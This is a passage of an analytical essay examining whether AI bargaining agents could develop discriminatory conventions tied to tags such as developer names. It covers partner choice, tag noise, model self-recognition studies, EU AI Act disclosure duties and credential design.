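The claim that unequal conventions can exist still holds. Weisbuch agrees with the original work that meaningless tags can divide a population into an upper and a lower class, and Poza and colleagues found the same patterns under both decision rules. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) also supports the claim, using a model in which agents have no memory of past opponents. It analyses a hiring market in which firms and candidates take turns making offers, either side can walk away at a cost, and agents foresee the consequences of their moves. The candidates are equally skilled, but half play one strategy and half another. If each round of delay shrinks the pie by a tenth and walking away costs 40 percent of it, one equilibrium gives the first kind of candidate 71 percent of the pie and the second kind 8 percent. No agent can do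 better by changing its strategy alone. Unequal treatment of equals therefore doesn't require short-sighted agents, although Kamp and Fish prove only that such equilibria exist, and equal ones exist in the same market.

Unequal conventions are more persistent in Weisbuch's version. In the original model, errors eventually dislodge a discriminatory convention. In his, the convention is an attractor, a state towards which the learning process keeps pulling the population. In a follow-up, *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity* (Weisbuch, 2018), he calculated that with β at 2 and γ at 0.1, an agent settled on demanding 70 departs from that demand less than once in a million choices. The corresponding agent in Axtell and colleagues' tagged runs departs from its best reply in about 13 percent of choices.

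This evidence weakens the claim that classes are likely to arise, but it covers only populations in which everyone can meet everyone. In the same follow-up, agents who played only their neighbours on a grid formed unequal patches from neutral starts, without any tags. *The emergence of segregation* (2020) points the other way. Its simulated agents learned by reinforcement and organised themselves around arbitrary markers only when the available equilibria had equal payoffs. If one equilibrium was better for everybody, they generally found it and ignored the markers. The Nash demand game lies between these cases, because its three equilibria divide the same total differently and none is better for both players.

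### Where a starting bias could come from

Weisbuch's conclusion would settle the matter for AI agents that started without any leaning, but language models may start with one because they learn from text written by people, who have long divided things unequally. Kamp and Fish mention that women may follow a norm against negotiating for higher pay, which contributes to the pay gap. A model that had learned this pattern could predict less resistance from a counterpart with a woman's name and open with a higher demand. In Weisbuch's simulations, a leaning in only one group was enough for the other, which started neutral, to learn to give way.

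Some evidence suggests that language models start out with group bias. Chen cites two 2026 papers that report human-like in-group bias in language-model agents. One of them reports it in minimal groups, whose labels mean nothing. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly sorted 64 agents into two such groups and had them allocate payoffs so that a gain for one recipient was always a loss for another.

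In-group bias alone would not produce a discriminatory convention, though, because such a convention requires one group to yield. If dark and light agents both favour their own colour, both will demand 70 from the other and get nothing. Weisbuch's version needs one group to be more inclined than the other to claim the large share. Human text plausibly contains such asymmetries for gender, nationality or social rank, where one side has a history of deferring. It is much less likely to contain one for the names of two AI companies founded a few years ago. The reply therefore works best for tags that already mean something to people, unlike the arbitrary colours of the original model.

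Companies could create an asymmetry themselves. If one firm ships an agent that opens every negotiation aggressively and another ships one that is eager to close, every copy carrying a firm's name will share that firm's default. Differences between commercial agents would therefore often correlate with the tag from the start, whereas the simulated agents began with random differences unrelated to their colour.

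### The engineering objection

Even if every version of the simulation produced classes, an engineer could still object that nobody trained the simulated agents before their first game, gave them instructions or monitored the results. A company shapes an AI agent's behaviour before releasing it, can tell it to treat all counterparts equally, and can patch or replace it if something goes wrong. The idea of setting rules for artificial agents in advance is older than the bargaining model. Axtell and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Shoham and Tennenholtz on designing social laws for such agents "off-line", before they start to interact.

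A law requiring agents to always demand half would prevent classes. An agent that followed it would ignore its memory, so no experience could teach it to accept 30. The law would not have to cover every agent. Suppose dark agents are used to taking 70 from light agents, and a share s of the light agents begins to insist on 50. A dark agent that keeps demanding 70 now earns 70 × (1 − s) on average, while one that demands 50 gets 50 every time. Demanding 50 earns more once s exceeds two sevenths, or about 29 percent. After enough dark agents have switched, the remaining light agents also earn more by demanding 50.

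The light agents in the simulation could never organise such a campaign, but a company could start one with a single update. A committed minority can overturn a convention among language models as well. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports one run in which six of 24 agents displaced an established name for an object, though no one loses money when a name changes.

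It is hard to see what would defeat this plan in a population that one company fully controls. The replies all start from the fact that few markets will be like that.

Training does not settle every convention before deployment. In *SCARCE* (2026), prompts told a group of coding agents to allocate work mainly by bidding, but the agents still negotiated standing norms as they ran, such as an agreement to take turns for the rest of the session. Training had given them the ability to make such agreements but had not determined which ones they would make. This also counts against the bargaining model, because taking turns is a fair solution that the model's agents, which don't communicate, had no way to reach.

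"Treat all counterparts equally" is also hard to specify. The simulated agents already use one rule for both colours, and classes form because the agents apply it to different histories. To rule classes out, an instruction would have to either forbid the agent to use the tag or fix the agent's demand. But until enough dark agents change, a light agent that insists on half gets nothing from them when it could have had 30, and its user bears the loss.

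Kamp and Fish consider the engineering objection for agents that use a standard learning algorithm. Each agent picks the strategy that would have earned the most against everything its opponent has done so far, with a penalty for departing from a reference strategy. In the simplest game, one agent offers a share and the other sets the smallest share it will accept. The agents settle on the lowest of three starting numbers: the first offer, the responder's first minimum, and the minimum in the responder's reference strategy. If one agent offers half and the other starts with a minimum of one tenth, the responder can end up with a tenth or less. In a two-round game, a firm that first offers half to each of two equally qualified candidates can end up giving one a sixteenth of the pie and the other fifteen sixteenths, only because the candidates began with different strategies.

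Kamp and Fish concede that a designer could avoid these outcomes by choosing the starting values carefully. But they argue that no designer controls the whole system in practice, and that starting values represent things that really vary, such as a negotiator's aggressiveness, past experience and outside options. Their learning results concern two players without tags, so the results show unequal bargains between individuals but not the emergence of classes. For classes to emerge, the starting values would have to differ by tag, as they would if each company shipped its own defaults.

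Patching requires somebody to notice the problem and have a reason to fix it. A discriminatory convention produces no failed deals, so a company that tracks only how often its agent reaches agreement would not notice it. The company whose agents take 70 has satisfied customers and little reason to intervene, unlike the company whose agents take 30. If the tag is the disadvantaged company's own name, that company can update all the agents that carry it. If the tag is something broader, such as "AI", many competing firms run the agents that carry it. A firm that runs 5 percent of them falls far short of the 29 percent needed to change what the other side demands, and would lose deals by trying alone.

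## Whether AI agents meet at random or choose their partners

A firm whose agents insist on half loses deals only if those agents can't find better partners. In the bargaining model they can't, because it assigns partners at random. AI agents that shop or negotiate are more likely to search for partners, pick from a platform's ranked list, or keep dealing with the same supplier.

### What the lottery does

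Random matching gives all members of a group similar experiences of the other group. Suppose there are 50 dark and 50 light agents, and a light agent remembers its last 20 encounters with dark agents. Those encounters involve on average about 17 different dark agents, a third of the dark group. Light agents therefore remember similar demands even if they have never met each other, and the whole group comes to expect the same treatment.

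Under random pairing, a disadvantaged agent also lacks two defences that a person would try first. A light agent can't leave a dark partner that demands 70 to look for one that asks for 50. It also can't build a reputation for standing firm, because its partners don't record who it was. A dark agent likewise gains nothing by being fair, since light agents can't recognise it later or seek it out.

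### Bargaining with neighbours

Axtell and colleagues found that an untagged population takes exponentially longer to escape the fractious state as it grows. In a footnote, they add that neighbourhoods can greatly weaken this dependence on size, because a local switch involves only a few agents. They also warn that neighbours who meet repeatedly are no longer anonymous.

In the model, change is faster in both directions when agents play only a few neighbours, because fewer agents have to change their demands to start it. A dark agent stops demanding 70 once two sevenths of its light partners insist on half. That takes 15 of the 50 light agents under random matching, but only two if the dark agent plays four light neighbours. Equal sharing is also easier to upset. A light agent used to getting 50 gives way once more than two fifths of its dark partners demand 70, which takes 21 of the 50 dark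 agents under random matching but only two of four neighbours.

Without tags, replacing random meetings with fixed neighbours usually favours equality. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) placed 10,000 agents on a square grid. Each agent divided ten dimes with each of its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. Everyone ended up demanding half in more than 99.5 percent of runs, after about 16 rounds of copying on average. When agents met strangers under the replicator dynamics, equal sharing took over in only 62 percent of runs and needed about 46 rounds. To test whether the fixed neighbours or the copying rule caused the difference, Alexander and Skyrms gave each agent a new random set of neighbours every round. Everyone then ended up sharing equally in just under 70 percent of runs.

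A patch of equal sharers grows because agents along its edge copy the more successful demand. If an agent just outside the patch demands six dimes, its deals with the three neighbours demanding five fail. Even if its other five neighbours all demand four, it earns only 30 dimes. The equal sharers facing it earn 35, and those one row further back earn 40.

This argument doesn't apply to a population with tags. Suppose that agents copy only their own colour, and that a patch of equal sharing borders a patch where dark agents take 70 from light ones. At the border, dark agents see other dark agents earning more on the unequal side and copy their demand for 70, while light agents see other light agents earning more on the equal side and copy their demand for 50. Neither patch has an obvious advantage. The outcome also depends on the learning rule, as the unequal patches on Weisbuch's grid showed.

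Poza and colleagues placed 100 tagged agents, 50 dark and 50 light, on a 10 by 10 grid whose opposite edges join (a torus), and had each agent play its eight neighbours. The agents used the simpler of the team's decision rules, which favours discrimination. Every outcome seen under random matching appeared again. Poza and colleagues report which outcomes are possible but not how often each occurred, so the runs show that discriminatory conventions can exist among neighbours but don't show how likely they are.

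New outcomes appeared when each colour occupied a single block, so that the two colours met at two separate borders. Only agents on a border ever played the other colour, and each border developed its own convention. In some runs, dark agents took the large share at both borders. In others, they took it at one border and yielded it at the other, or agents shared equally at one border but not at the other. When the favoured colour differs between borders, many deals are unequal but neither colour is favoured throughout the population.

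Discriminatory conventions also formed on less regular networks. Rubin and O'Connor (2018), in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, randomly linked 20 to 100 tagged agents and had them make the best reply to their current partners. The two groups most often settled on equal shares, but a significant proportion of runs ended in discrimination. Changing how likely agents were to have links within their own group did not affect which group got the larger share.

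The number of links to the other group did matter. Suppose agents split a pie of 10 by demanding 4, 5 or 6, and everyone's first demand is random. For an agent with one partner in the other group, 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely to be the best reply. For an agent with two, the best reply is 4 five times out of nine and 6 only once in nine, because either partner could demand too much for a high demand to succeed. Members of a small group have more links to the other group than members of a large group do, so they start out more cautious, and the large group learns to demand 6.

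### Leaving a bad deal

An agent that can choose its partners doesn't have to accept whatever a fixed set of neighbours offers. *Free to choose*, a paper on the evolution of human morality, describes the freedom to switch partners as an "outside option" that lets people respond to unfair sharing without reforming the person responsible. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* argues that in a market with partner choice, each side's other opportunities determine how the two divide their gains.

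Suppose a light agent meets a dark agent that demands 70 points of the pie. The light agent can accept 30, or it can look for another partner, losing c points with each search. If a share q of possible partners would split equally with it, it needs 1/q searches on average to find one. Holding out for an equal split therefore yields 50 − c/q points on average, which is more than 30 when c is less than 20q.

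| Partners who would split equally | Search costs 1 | Search costs 4 | Search costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 42 | 30 |
| 20% | 45 | 30 | 0 |
| 10% | 40 | 10 | −50 |

If half of all partners are fair and each search takes 4 points off the light agent's payoff, the light agent can expect 42 points by leaving, so it should refuse 30. The dark agent could still demand 58, because a light agent that expects 42 elsewhere has no reason to turn down 42 now. Search then narrows the gap between them from 40 points to 16. The original model allows only three demands, so there the dark agent would have to lower its demand to 50.

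When every partner available to the light agent follows the convention, q is zero. The next partner will also demand 70, so even a search that takes very little effort is wasted, and the light agent should accept 30.

A dark agent could offer an equal split, asking for 50 points instead of 70. In the model, it would lose 20 points a game and get no extra games. In a market where agents choose their partners, a fair agent can attract business, and software can often handle many deals at once. The fair agent earns more overall if it makes over 40 percent more deals. This works only if light agents can tell it from other dark agents, so they have to give its individual reputation more weight than its tag.

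Agents can stay selective even when rejecting a partner makes them less likely to play. In the simulations of *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, the rate of cooperation held at about 80 percent when each rejection halved an agent's chance of playing, and was 72 percent when each rejection cut that chance to a tenth. Those agents were choosing whom to help, not bargaining over how to divide a resource, but the result suggests that partner choice can put pressure on bad partners even when rejection carries a penalty.

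Letting agents leave their partners does not necessarily make anyone fairer. In a second model, Rubin and O'Connor held a discriminatory convention fixed and let agents choose their links. Each side got 5 from a deal within a group, while a deal between groups gave 6 to the majority agent and 4 to the minority agent. Either partner could end a link, but both had to agree to a new one. Minority agents dropped majority partners as soon as they found replacements in their own group, until at least 95 percent of links were within groups. Few agents still accepted the smaller share, because the groups had almost stopped dealing with each other.

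Whether the groups stay separate depends on how much they lose by it. If a deal within a group produces 10 and is split equally, each agent gets 5. If a deal between groups produces 12, a minority agent that receives 40 percent gets 4.8 and still prefers its own group. If it produces 14, the agent gets 5.6 and accepts the unequal terms, gaining 0.6 over a deal within its own group while its partner gains 3.4.

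When Rubin and O'Connor let demands and links change together, agents tended to drop the unfair links between groups and keep the fair ones. Some majority agents lost all their minority partners, so they never revised their demand for the large share from that group. An auditor who looked only at completed deals between AI agents would not see that an agent would still make such a demand.

Whether an AI agent can escape in this way depends on what its tag marks. If the tag is the name of the company that built it, both buyers and sellers will include agents from that company, and a badly treated buyer can look for a seller with its own tag. If all the buyers carry one tag and all the sellers another, a buyer cannot do this, because the only agents that share its tag are other buyers, which have nothing to sell it. A buyer that refuses to deal with the other group then makes no deal at all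 and gets nothing, which is worse than accepting 30.

### How agents find partners now

The announcement of Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* lists several ways the market could develop. Only customers or only businesses might use agents. Companies might run closed platforms and control which agents meet, or agents might deal freely across an open market. Only the open market would give an agent much freedom to leave, and the agent might not use that freedom.

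In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents choose partners in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by a language model. A customer's agent searched a catalogue, messaged businesses it selected, received proposals and paid for one. It was told to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. They also chose the first proposal that arrived 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later one. When the number of search results rose from three to 100 in the restaurant market, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

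An agent that takes the first acceptable proposal behaves as if searching were very difficult, even though sending another message takes it almost no effort. Its partner is whoever answers fastest, which is close to random matching unless agents with one tag answer faster than the others. The models tested were from 2025, and a developer could instruct an agent to wait for several offers. The platform also influences matching by choosing which partners to list. When given the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers, so a platform that left fair partners off the list could do as much harm as one that made searching difficult.

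Agents chose more actively in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where they traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees for a week in December 2025. The software picked at random which agent went next, but that agent decided what to post and which listings to answer. In the version whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Competition helped some sellers. In one version of the market, an agent running the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and rival bidders pushed the price to $65. In another version, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. Across all versions, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The gap came from a difference in ability, not a convention about tags, but it persisted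 even though agents could choose their partners. The owners rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and owners who don't notice a bad deal have no reason to look for a better one.

Neither trial could have produced a discriminatory convention or ruled one out, because the agents in Microsoft's market did not learn from earlier transactions and Anthropic's market lasted only a week.

A market can also use a central mechanism to assign partners, so that agents neither choose them nor meet at random. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tests language-model agents in such markets and reports finding no earlier systematic study of the question. The mechanism's designer could hide agents' tags from it, or could base it on preferences that already reflect those tags.

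Fixed supply relationships differ most from the model. A purchasing agent that reorders from one supplier every week can base its expectations on their history instead of on a tag. Leaving may require a new contract and new software connections, so the search cost is high and a bad bargain can last. But that bargain would be specific to the two parties, and another supplier might have a different one.

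### Networks of language models

Language models do form such local conventions. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) reports 432 simulations of a naming game, in which two agents each pick one of ten letters and score only if they match. Sixteen agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash played on fixed networks where each agent had three neighbours, and they remembered their last two, five or ten games. Four of the networks mixed agents widely, while the other four were more clustered or centralised, so information spread through them slowly.

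More competing letters survived in the clustered networks at every memory length. Neighbours in these networks still matched in about nine games out of ten, because most disagreement was between clusters. Agents that bridged two clusters did worst, since they kept receiving conflicting evidence.

A longer memory helped clustered networks settle into their final pattern sooner but slowed well-mixed ones. Clustered networks took about 190 rounds with a memory of ten games and 926 with a memory of two. Well-mixed networks took 615 rounds with a memory of ten and 419 with a memory of two. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that a long memory lets agents in a cluster settle quickly on their own letter, but in a mixed network it preserves outdated evidence from elsewhere.

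The agents' choices fitted a forecast based on their partners' recent choices better than a rule of repeating whatever had earned a reward. Agents in the bargaining model decide in a similar way. But the naming game has no tags, and neither player does worse than the other because every letter gives both the same reward. The game supports the expectation that separate clusters will hold separate conventions, but it provides no evidence that those conventions will be unequal.

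### Shared memory as a substitute for mixing

Discriminatory conventions therefore don't require random matching, but they will favor the same tag everywhere only if something mixes agents' experience. A company can do this without random matching by pooling its agents' experience in a shared memory or through retraining, so that each agent learns from deals in markets it has never entered. The two borders on the torus of Poza and colleagues could hold opposite conventions because no information passed between them. A shared memory that recorded only tags and demands would connect them, and the more common convention could spread to both.

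Whether such a convention lasts depends more on whether disadvantaged agents can leave for a fairer partner than on whether agents meet at random. A disadvantaged agent has reason to keep accepting 30 if every possible partner follows the convention, or if it would lose more by searching than it would gain from a fair deal. It has much less reason if it can easily find a fair partner and compares offers before accepting one. None of these studies reports how often the same tagged agents reach a convention under random matching and under free choice, so the effect of matching on the chance that one arises is still unknown.

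## Whether AI agents can see each other's tags, and change them

A light agent that can't find a fairer partner might still escape a bad convention by hiding or changing the tag that marks it as light. The bargaining model rules this out because every agent's tag is always visible and never changes. But an AI agent's name is a line of text that its operator can edit.

A tag supports a discriminatory convention only if it helps agents predict what a partner will demand. If many agents showing the light tag were really dark agents, a dark agent demanding 70 would often meet a partner demanding more than 30, and the deal would fail.

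In *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues tested how much information a tag has to carry. Their simulations have 50 blue agents and 50 red ones. In each game, two agents divide a pie of 10 by each demanding 4, 5 or 6. Each agent has one demand for partners showing tag A and another for partners showing tag B. At the start, blues show A and reds show B. In every round, each agent plays all the others. The simulation then pairs each agent with a member of its own group, and the lower earner copies the other with a probability proportional to the gap in their earnings.

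In most versions the blues also have more power, in the form of a higher disagreement point, which makes them more likely to end up with the larger share.

### Agents that can copy a tag

In one model, each agent has a 2 percent chance per round of copying the tag of an agent from either group. An agent that copies a member of its own group with a higher payoff also takes on that agent's tag. Equal sharing is much more common in this model than when tags are fixed, even when the two groups have equal power.

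A disguise can spread because it earns the wearer more. Suppose that blues demand 6 from reds, reds demand 4 from blues, and each group shares equally among its own members. A red that demands 5 from a blue gets nothing. But if that red shows the blues' tag, A, the blue treats it as another blue and demands 5, so both get 5. The disguised red earns more than other reds, so they start to copy it. Once most reds show A, blues can no longer tell which partners will accept 4.

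The outcome depends on which group can change its tags. Equal sharing was likely when only the reds could change theirs, but when only the blues could, they tended to win because they had good reason to keep a tag that set them apart.

A shared tag doesn't always protect the weaker group. In some runs everyone ended up showing the same tag, yet blues demanded 6 from everyone and reds demanded 4. If a blue gets 3 whenever a deal fails, demanding 6 gets it 6 from each red and 3 from each blue, an average of about 4.5, while demanding 4 or 5 would get it about 4. If it got nothing from a failed deal, it would average only 3 by demanding 6 and would do better demanding 4. This outcome also depends on each group copying demands only from its own members, as happens when a company updates only its own agents. Hiding tags would therefore give less protection against a company whose agents lose little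 when a deal fails.

### Tags that are sometimes wrong

In another model, agents can't choose their tags but sometimes show the wrong one. Blues have a disagreement point of 3, and reds 0. The table gives the results of 100 runs at each setting, with errors in only one group's tags at a time.

| How often the tag is wrong | Errors in the weaker group's tag: equal sharing | Errors in the weaker group's tag: stronger group takes 6 | Errors in the stronger group's tag: equal sharing | Errors in the stronger group's tag: stronger group takes 6 |
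|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 26% | 72% | 26% | 72% |
| 25% of the time | 43% | 56% | 88% | 10% |
| 50% | 52% | 46% | 92% | 3% |
| 75% | 83% | 6% | 96% | 0% |
| Always | 95% | 0% | 93% | 0% |

Swapping the names of the two tags should have no effect, but it changed the error-free results to 19 and 78 percent, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Popa-Wyatt and colleagues conclude that moderate noise is often enough to restore fairness. Their figures support this best when the stronger group's tag is unreliable. An error rate of 25 percent in that tag raised equal sharing from 26 to 88 percent, while the same error rate in the weaker group's tag raised it only to 43 percent. With a 25 percent error rate in both tags, equal sharing emerged in 97 percent of runs.

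The difference comes from what happens to an agent that shows the wrong tag under the unequal convention. If a red shows A, it demands 4 from a blue partner, who demands 5, and it demands 5 from a red partner, who demands 4. Both deals succeed. If a blue shows B, it demands 5 from a blue partner, who demands 6, and it demands 6 from a red partner, who demands 5. Both deals fail. When blues show the wrong tag, high demands therefore lose them whole deals, whereas reds that show the wrong tag lose at most one unit per deal.

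Popa-Wyatt and colleagues tested noisy tags only with a power gap, but the original game has the same asymmetry without one. Take dark and light groups of equal size that share equally among themselves, while dark agents demand 70 from light ones. Assume that no agent knows how its partner has read its tag. We can then work out when the errors are frequent enough to change an agent's best reply:

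- If only the dark agents' tag is unreliable, they do better to stop demanding 70 once it is wrong more than about 18 percent of the time.
- If only the light agents' tag is unreliable, they do better to stop accepting 30 once it is wrong more than about 43 percent of the time.
- If both tags are equally unreliable, dark agents do better to stop demanding 70 once more than one tag in six is wrong.

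These thresholds show when an existing convention would stop being worth following. The simulations started from random demands, so they are evidence about whether a convention arises.

The last of the three models replaces the two tags with a scale from 0 to 1. Blues start in the lower half and reds in the upper half. Each agent has one demand for partners whose tags are within a certain distance of its own, and another for everyone else. When an agent copies a member of its group with a higher payoff, its tag moves a tenth of the way towards that member's tag. Over 100 runs, the two groups usually shared equally where their tags had drifted together, and unequal sharing occurred where the tags had stayed apart. This agrees with the simpler models, but it doesn't prove that mixed tags caused the equal sharing, because tags and demands changed at the same time.

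### Which tags AI agents can read

An AI agent can most easily tell whether a counterpart is a person, a particular developer's model or a copy of itself by reading a name or label. Without one, the agent has to rely on how the counterpart writes.

Writing style does affect how language models choose. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models two descriptions of the same product, academic paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend, without revealing who had written which. Models chose the product that GPT-4 had described 89 percent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78 against 61 percent) and films (70 against 58 percent). There were only 13 human judges, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

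The models may like the style without recognising a machine as the author. This preference also doesn't show that they would demand more or less from an author of either kind, which is what a bargaining convention requires. A person can acquire the favored style by having a model write the description, though Laurito and colleagues worry about people who can't or won't pay for that help.

The same experiment can be used to test whether models favor their own writing, because the five models that wrote the descriptions also made the choices. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, compared how each model treated its own text with how it treated the others', adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each chooser favored machine-written text in general. The remaining preference for a model's own text was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish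 from chance. The test would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, but the analysis uses the original public data.

More recent models do react to their own family's writing, though not all in the same way. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. When the texts carried no author's name, GPT and Gemini scored their own family's texts 0.34 and 0.55 points higher on a ten-point scale than the texts' general quality predicted, while Claude scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower.

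Popov also changed the author named in the file name without changing the text. All three models scored files slightly higher, by 0.11 to 0.13 points, when the name was a human's rather than an AI model's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models also ranked work with a human label above work with an AI label. A model can therefore favor machine-written prose and still score it lower when told that a machine wrote it.

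The effect of a label also depended on the text. In an earlier test on four texts Popov had written, Claude scored one of them 0.56 points lower when the file name credited Claude rather than a rival model, and another 0.75 points higher. A convention needs agents to respond to the same tag similarly from one deal to the next. It is less likely to form when a label raises some scores and lowers others, although agents that remember past deals could still learn a consistent response.

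Agents that shop for users respond to names too. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), 12 agent models favored some sources over others when choosing among items that met the same requirements, and controlled experiments showed that the source's identity itself affected their choices. The preference weakened when the agents were given the information they lacked about the items or were prompted to reconsider their assumptions about the source.

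The hardest tag to read is "copy of me". *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that classifiers, programs trained to sort text, can identify with high accuracy which model wrote a passage. Some experiments have found that models recognise their own writing at better-than-chance rates, but another found consistent failure across ten models. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) looked inside 25 models whose weights are public. In 13 of them, the internal representations distinguished the model's own messages from other text, but six of those 13 still couldn't recognise their messages. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models were more certain about what came next after reading their own text than after reading another model's, even when both had instructions to write like a pirate. A model can thus react differently to its own text without being able to identify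 it.

The tag "copy of me" also divides counterparts only into copies and everyone else. With two companies, that is enough for a discriminatory convention, because one company's agents can learn to demand 70 from outsiders while the other's learn to demand 30. With three or more, the tag works badly, because if agents from two companies demand 70 from all outsiders, they get nothing when they meet each other. A tag that names the company avoids this problem.

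### What the law requires agents to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has made one tag compulsory since August 2, 2026. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that a recent amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the transparency duties in force. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

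The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the duty applies to agents. An agent that can negotiate with people, or make bookings and purchases that involve them, has to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will meet people, the agent should identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. The duty doesn't cover background exchanges between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach a person. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

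Two agents that settle a price in the background therefore have no duty under this article to identify themselves to each other. To be safe, a provider may still build an agent that announces itself to everyone. The duty covers the tag "AI" but not the name of the developer or the model. Disclosing the user's name may matter more, since it can suggest gender or nationality, and agents might have learned from human text to treat people differently on that basis.

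The Act also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, and since December 2, 2026, this has applied to systems already on the market in August. Another agent could read such a mark, but it identifies the text and not the sender, because a person who has a model draft an offer may also send marked text.

Popa-Wyatt and colleagues point out that sumptuary laws, which regulated dress, once prevented marginalised racial groups from hiding their identity and so helped preserve inequity. The EU's rule is meant to prevent deception, but it also bars AI agents from hiding what they are. If people took the larger share from AI agents, an agent could not lawfully avoid this by posing as a person, whereas a person could send an agent if AI agents took the larger share from people.

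### Credentials and the cost of hiding

A tag is only a claim if other agents can't check it. Any agent can write that it represents a well-known company, and a model can follow an instruction to imitate a person's style. If agents lie often enough, the agents they bargain with have little reason to base their demands on such claims.

A cryptographic credential is much harder to fake. An issuer, such as a company or a public registry, writes a statement about the agent and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the issuer has. Anyone can check the signature with the issuer's public key. The statement also contains the agent's own public key. To prove that it hasn't copied another agent's credential, the agent uses its own private key to sign a fresh random number from its counterpart. An impostor could still steal the agent's private key, and the key's owner could lend it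 to another agent, but nobody can make up a valid credential without the issuer's private key.

The European Commission suggests something similar for agents. Its guidelines mention electronic attestations that would verify an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations. These would be held in the EU's digital identity wallets or in the business wallets the Commission has proposed.

Such a system would be useful because a seller needs to know that an agent has permission to spend its user's money, and someone harmed by an agent needs to know who is responsible. But if the credential shows a group name to every counterpart, that name becomes a nearly perfect tag. In the simulations, the stronger group won most often when tags were perfect.

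Making credentials optional wouldn't solve this. Suppose dark agents take 70 from light ones and can prove they are dark. A dark agent that doesn't show its credential looks light, so when it demands 70 from a light agent, the light agent demands 50 and both get nothing. Dark agents therefore have good reason to show their credentials, while light agents have no credential that would help them. If nearly all dark agents show credentials, the lack of one marks an agent as light. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues found the same result when only the stronger group could change its tags. To hide the tag effectively, a market would have to hide it for everyone.

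A platform could hide agents' tags from their counterparts and still keep the agents accountable, because a counterpart can discriminate only if it has the tag before the deal, and people investigating a harmful deal need the agent's identity afterwards. The platform could check each agent's credential, record its developer and user, and tell the counterpart only that the agent has authority to make the deal. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues recommend similar measures for people, such as orchestra auditions that hide who is playing.

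Hiding identity also has drawbacks. A fair agent can't attract more business if nobody recognises it, so the platform would need to give each agent a lasting pseudonym that reveals its own record but not its group. A counterpart may also have a legitimate reason to ask which model it is dealing with, for example if attackers have found a way to manipulate that model. When a deal involves a person, EU law still requires the agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents, so the platform could hide only the developer and the model.

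Hiding the developer's name during bargaining while keeping it on record seems worthwhile for routine deals, because it gives up little accountability. It will help only if agents can't work out the name from the way their counterparts write. In the original game, an agent that guessed its counterpart's group correctly more than five times in six would have enough information to maintain the convention, and trained classifiers may well do better than that on long passages. A platform could make guessing harder by having agents exchange only prices, quantities and delivery dates, but then they couldn't discuss other terms that might benefit both sides.

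## When tags mark real differences between the groups

An agent that identifies which company built its counterpart may learn something useful about that counterpart. In the original model it would learn nothing, because dark and light agents differ only in colour. Labels such as "AI", "human" or the name of a strong model often accompany real differences between groups. One group may have better alternatives when a deal fails, have more members in the market, or adjust its demands faster. Each of these differences can affect which group gets the larger share, even if everyone follows the same decision rule.

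### Fallback options as power

In these models, a group's power is its disagreement point, meaning what its members receive when a deal fails. LaCroix and O'Connor (2021), in *Power by Association*, describe John Nash's own solution to the bargaining problem, which he published in 1950. He argued that two rational players would choose the shares u₁ and u₂ that maximise

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement points. If both points are zero, the players split a pie of 100 equally. If one player can fall back on 20 and the other on nothing, the first gets 60 and the second 40, so that each gains 40 over its fallback.

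Agents in the evolutionary models don't reason this way, threaten each other or know each other's disagreement points. A higher disagreement point matters because it changes an agent's own best reply. The table shows how many surprising demands of 50 an agent must remember before it switches to 50 itself, given the original demands of 30, 50 and 70 and a memory of 20 opponents.

| Agent's disagreement point | Agent used to accepting 30 | Agent used to taking 70 |
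|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 7 | 9 |

An agent with a good fallback loses less when a deal fails, so it is quicker to refuse the small share and slower to stop demanding the large one.

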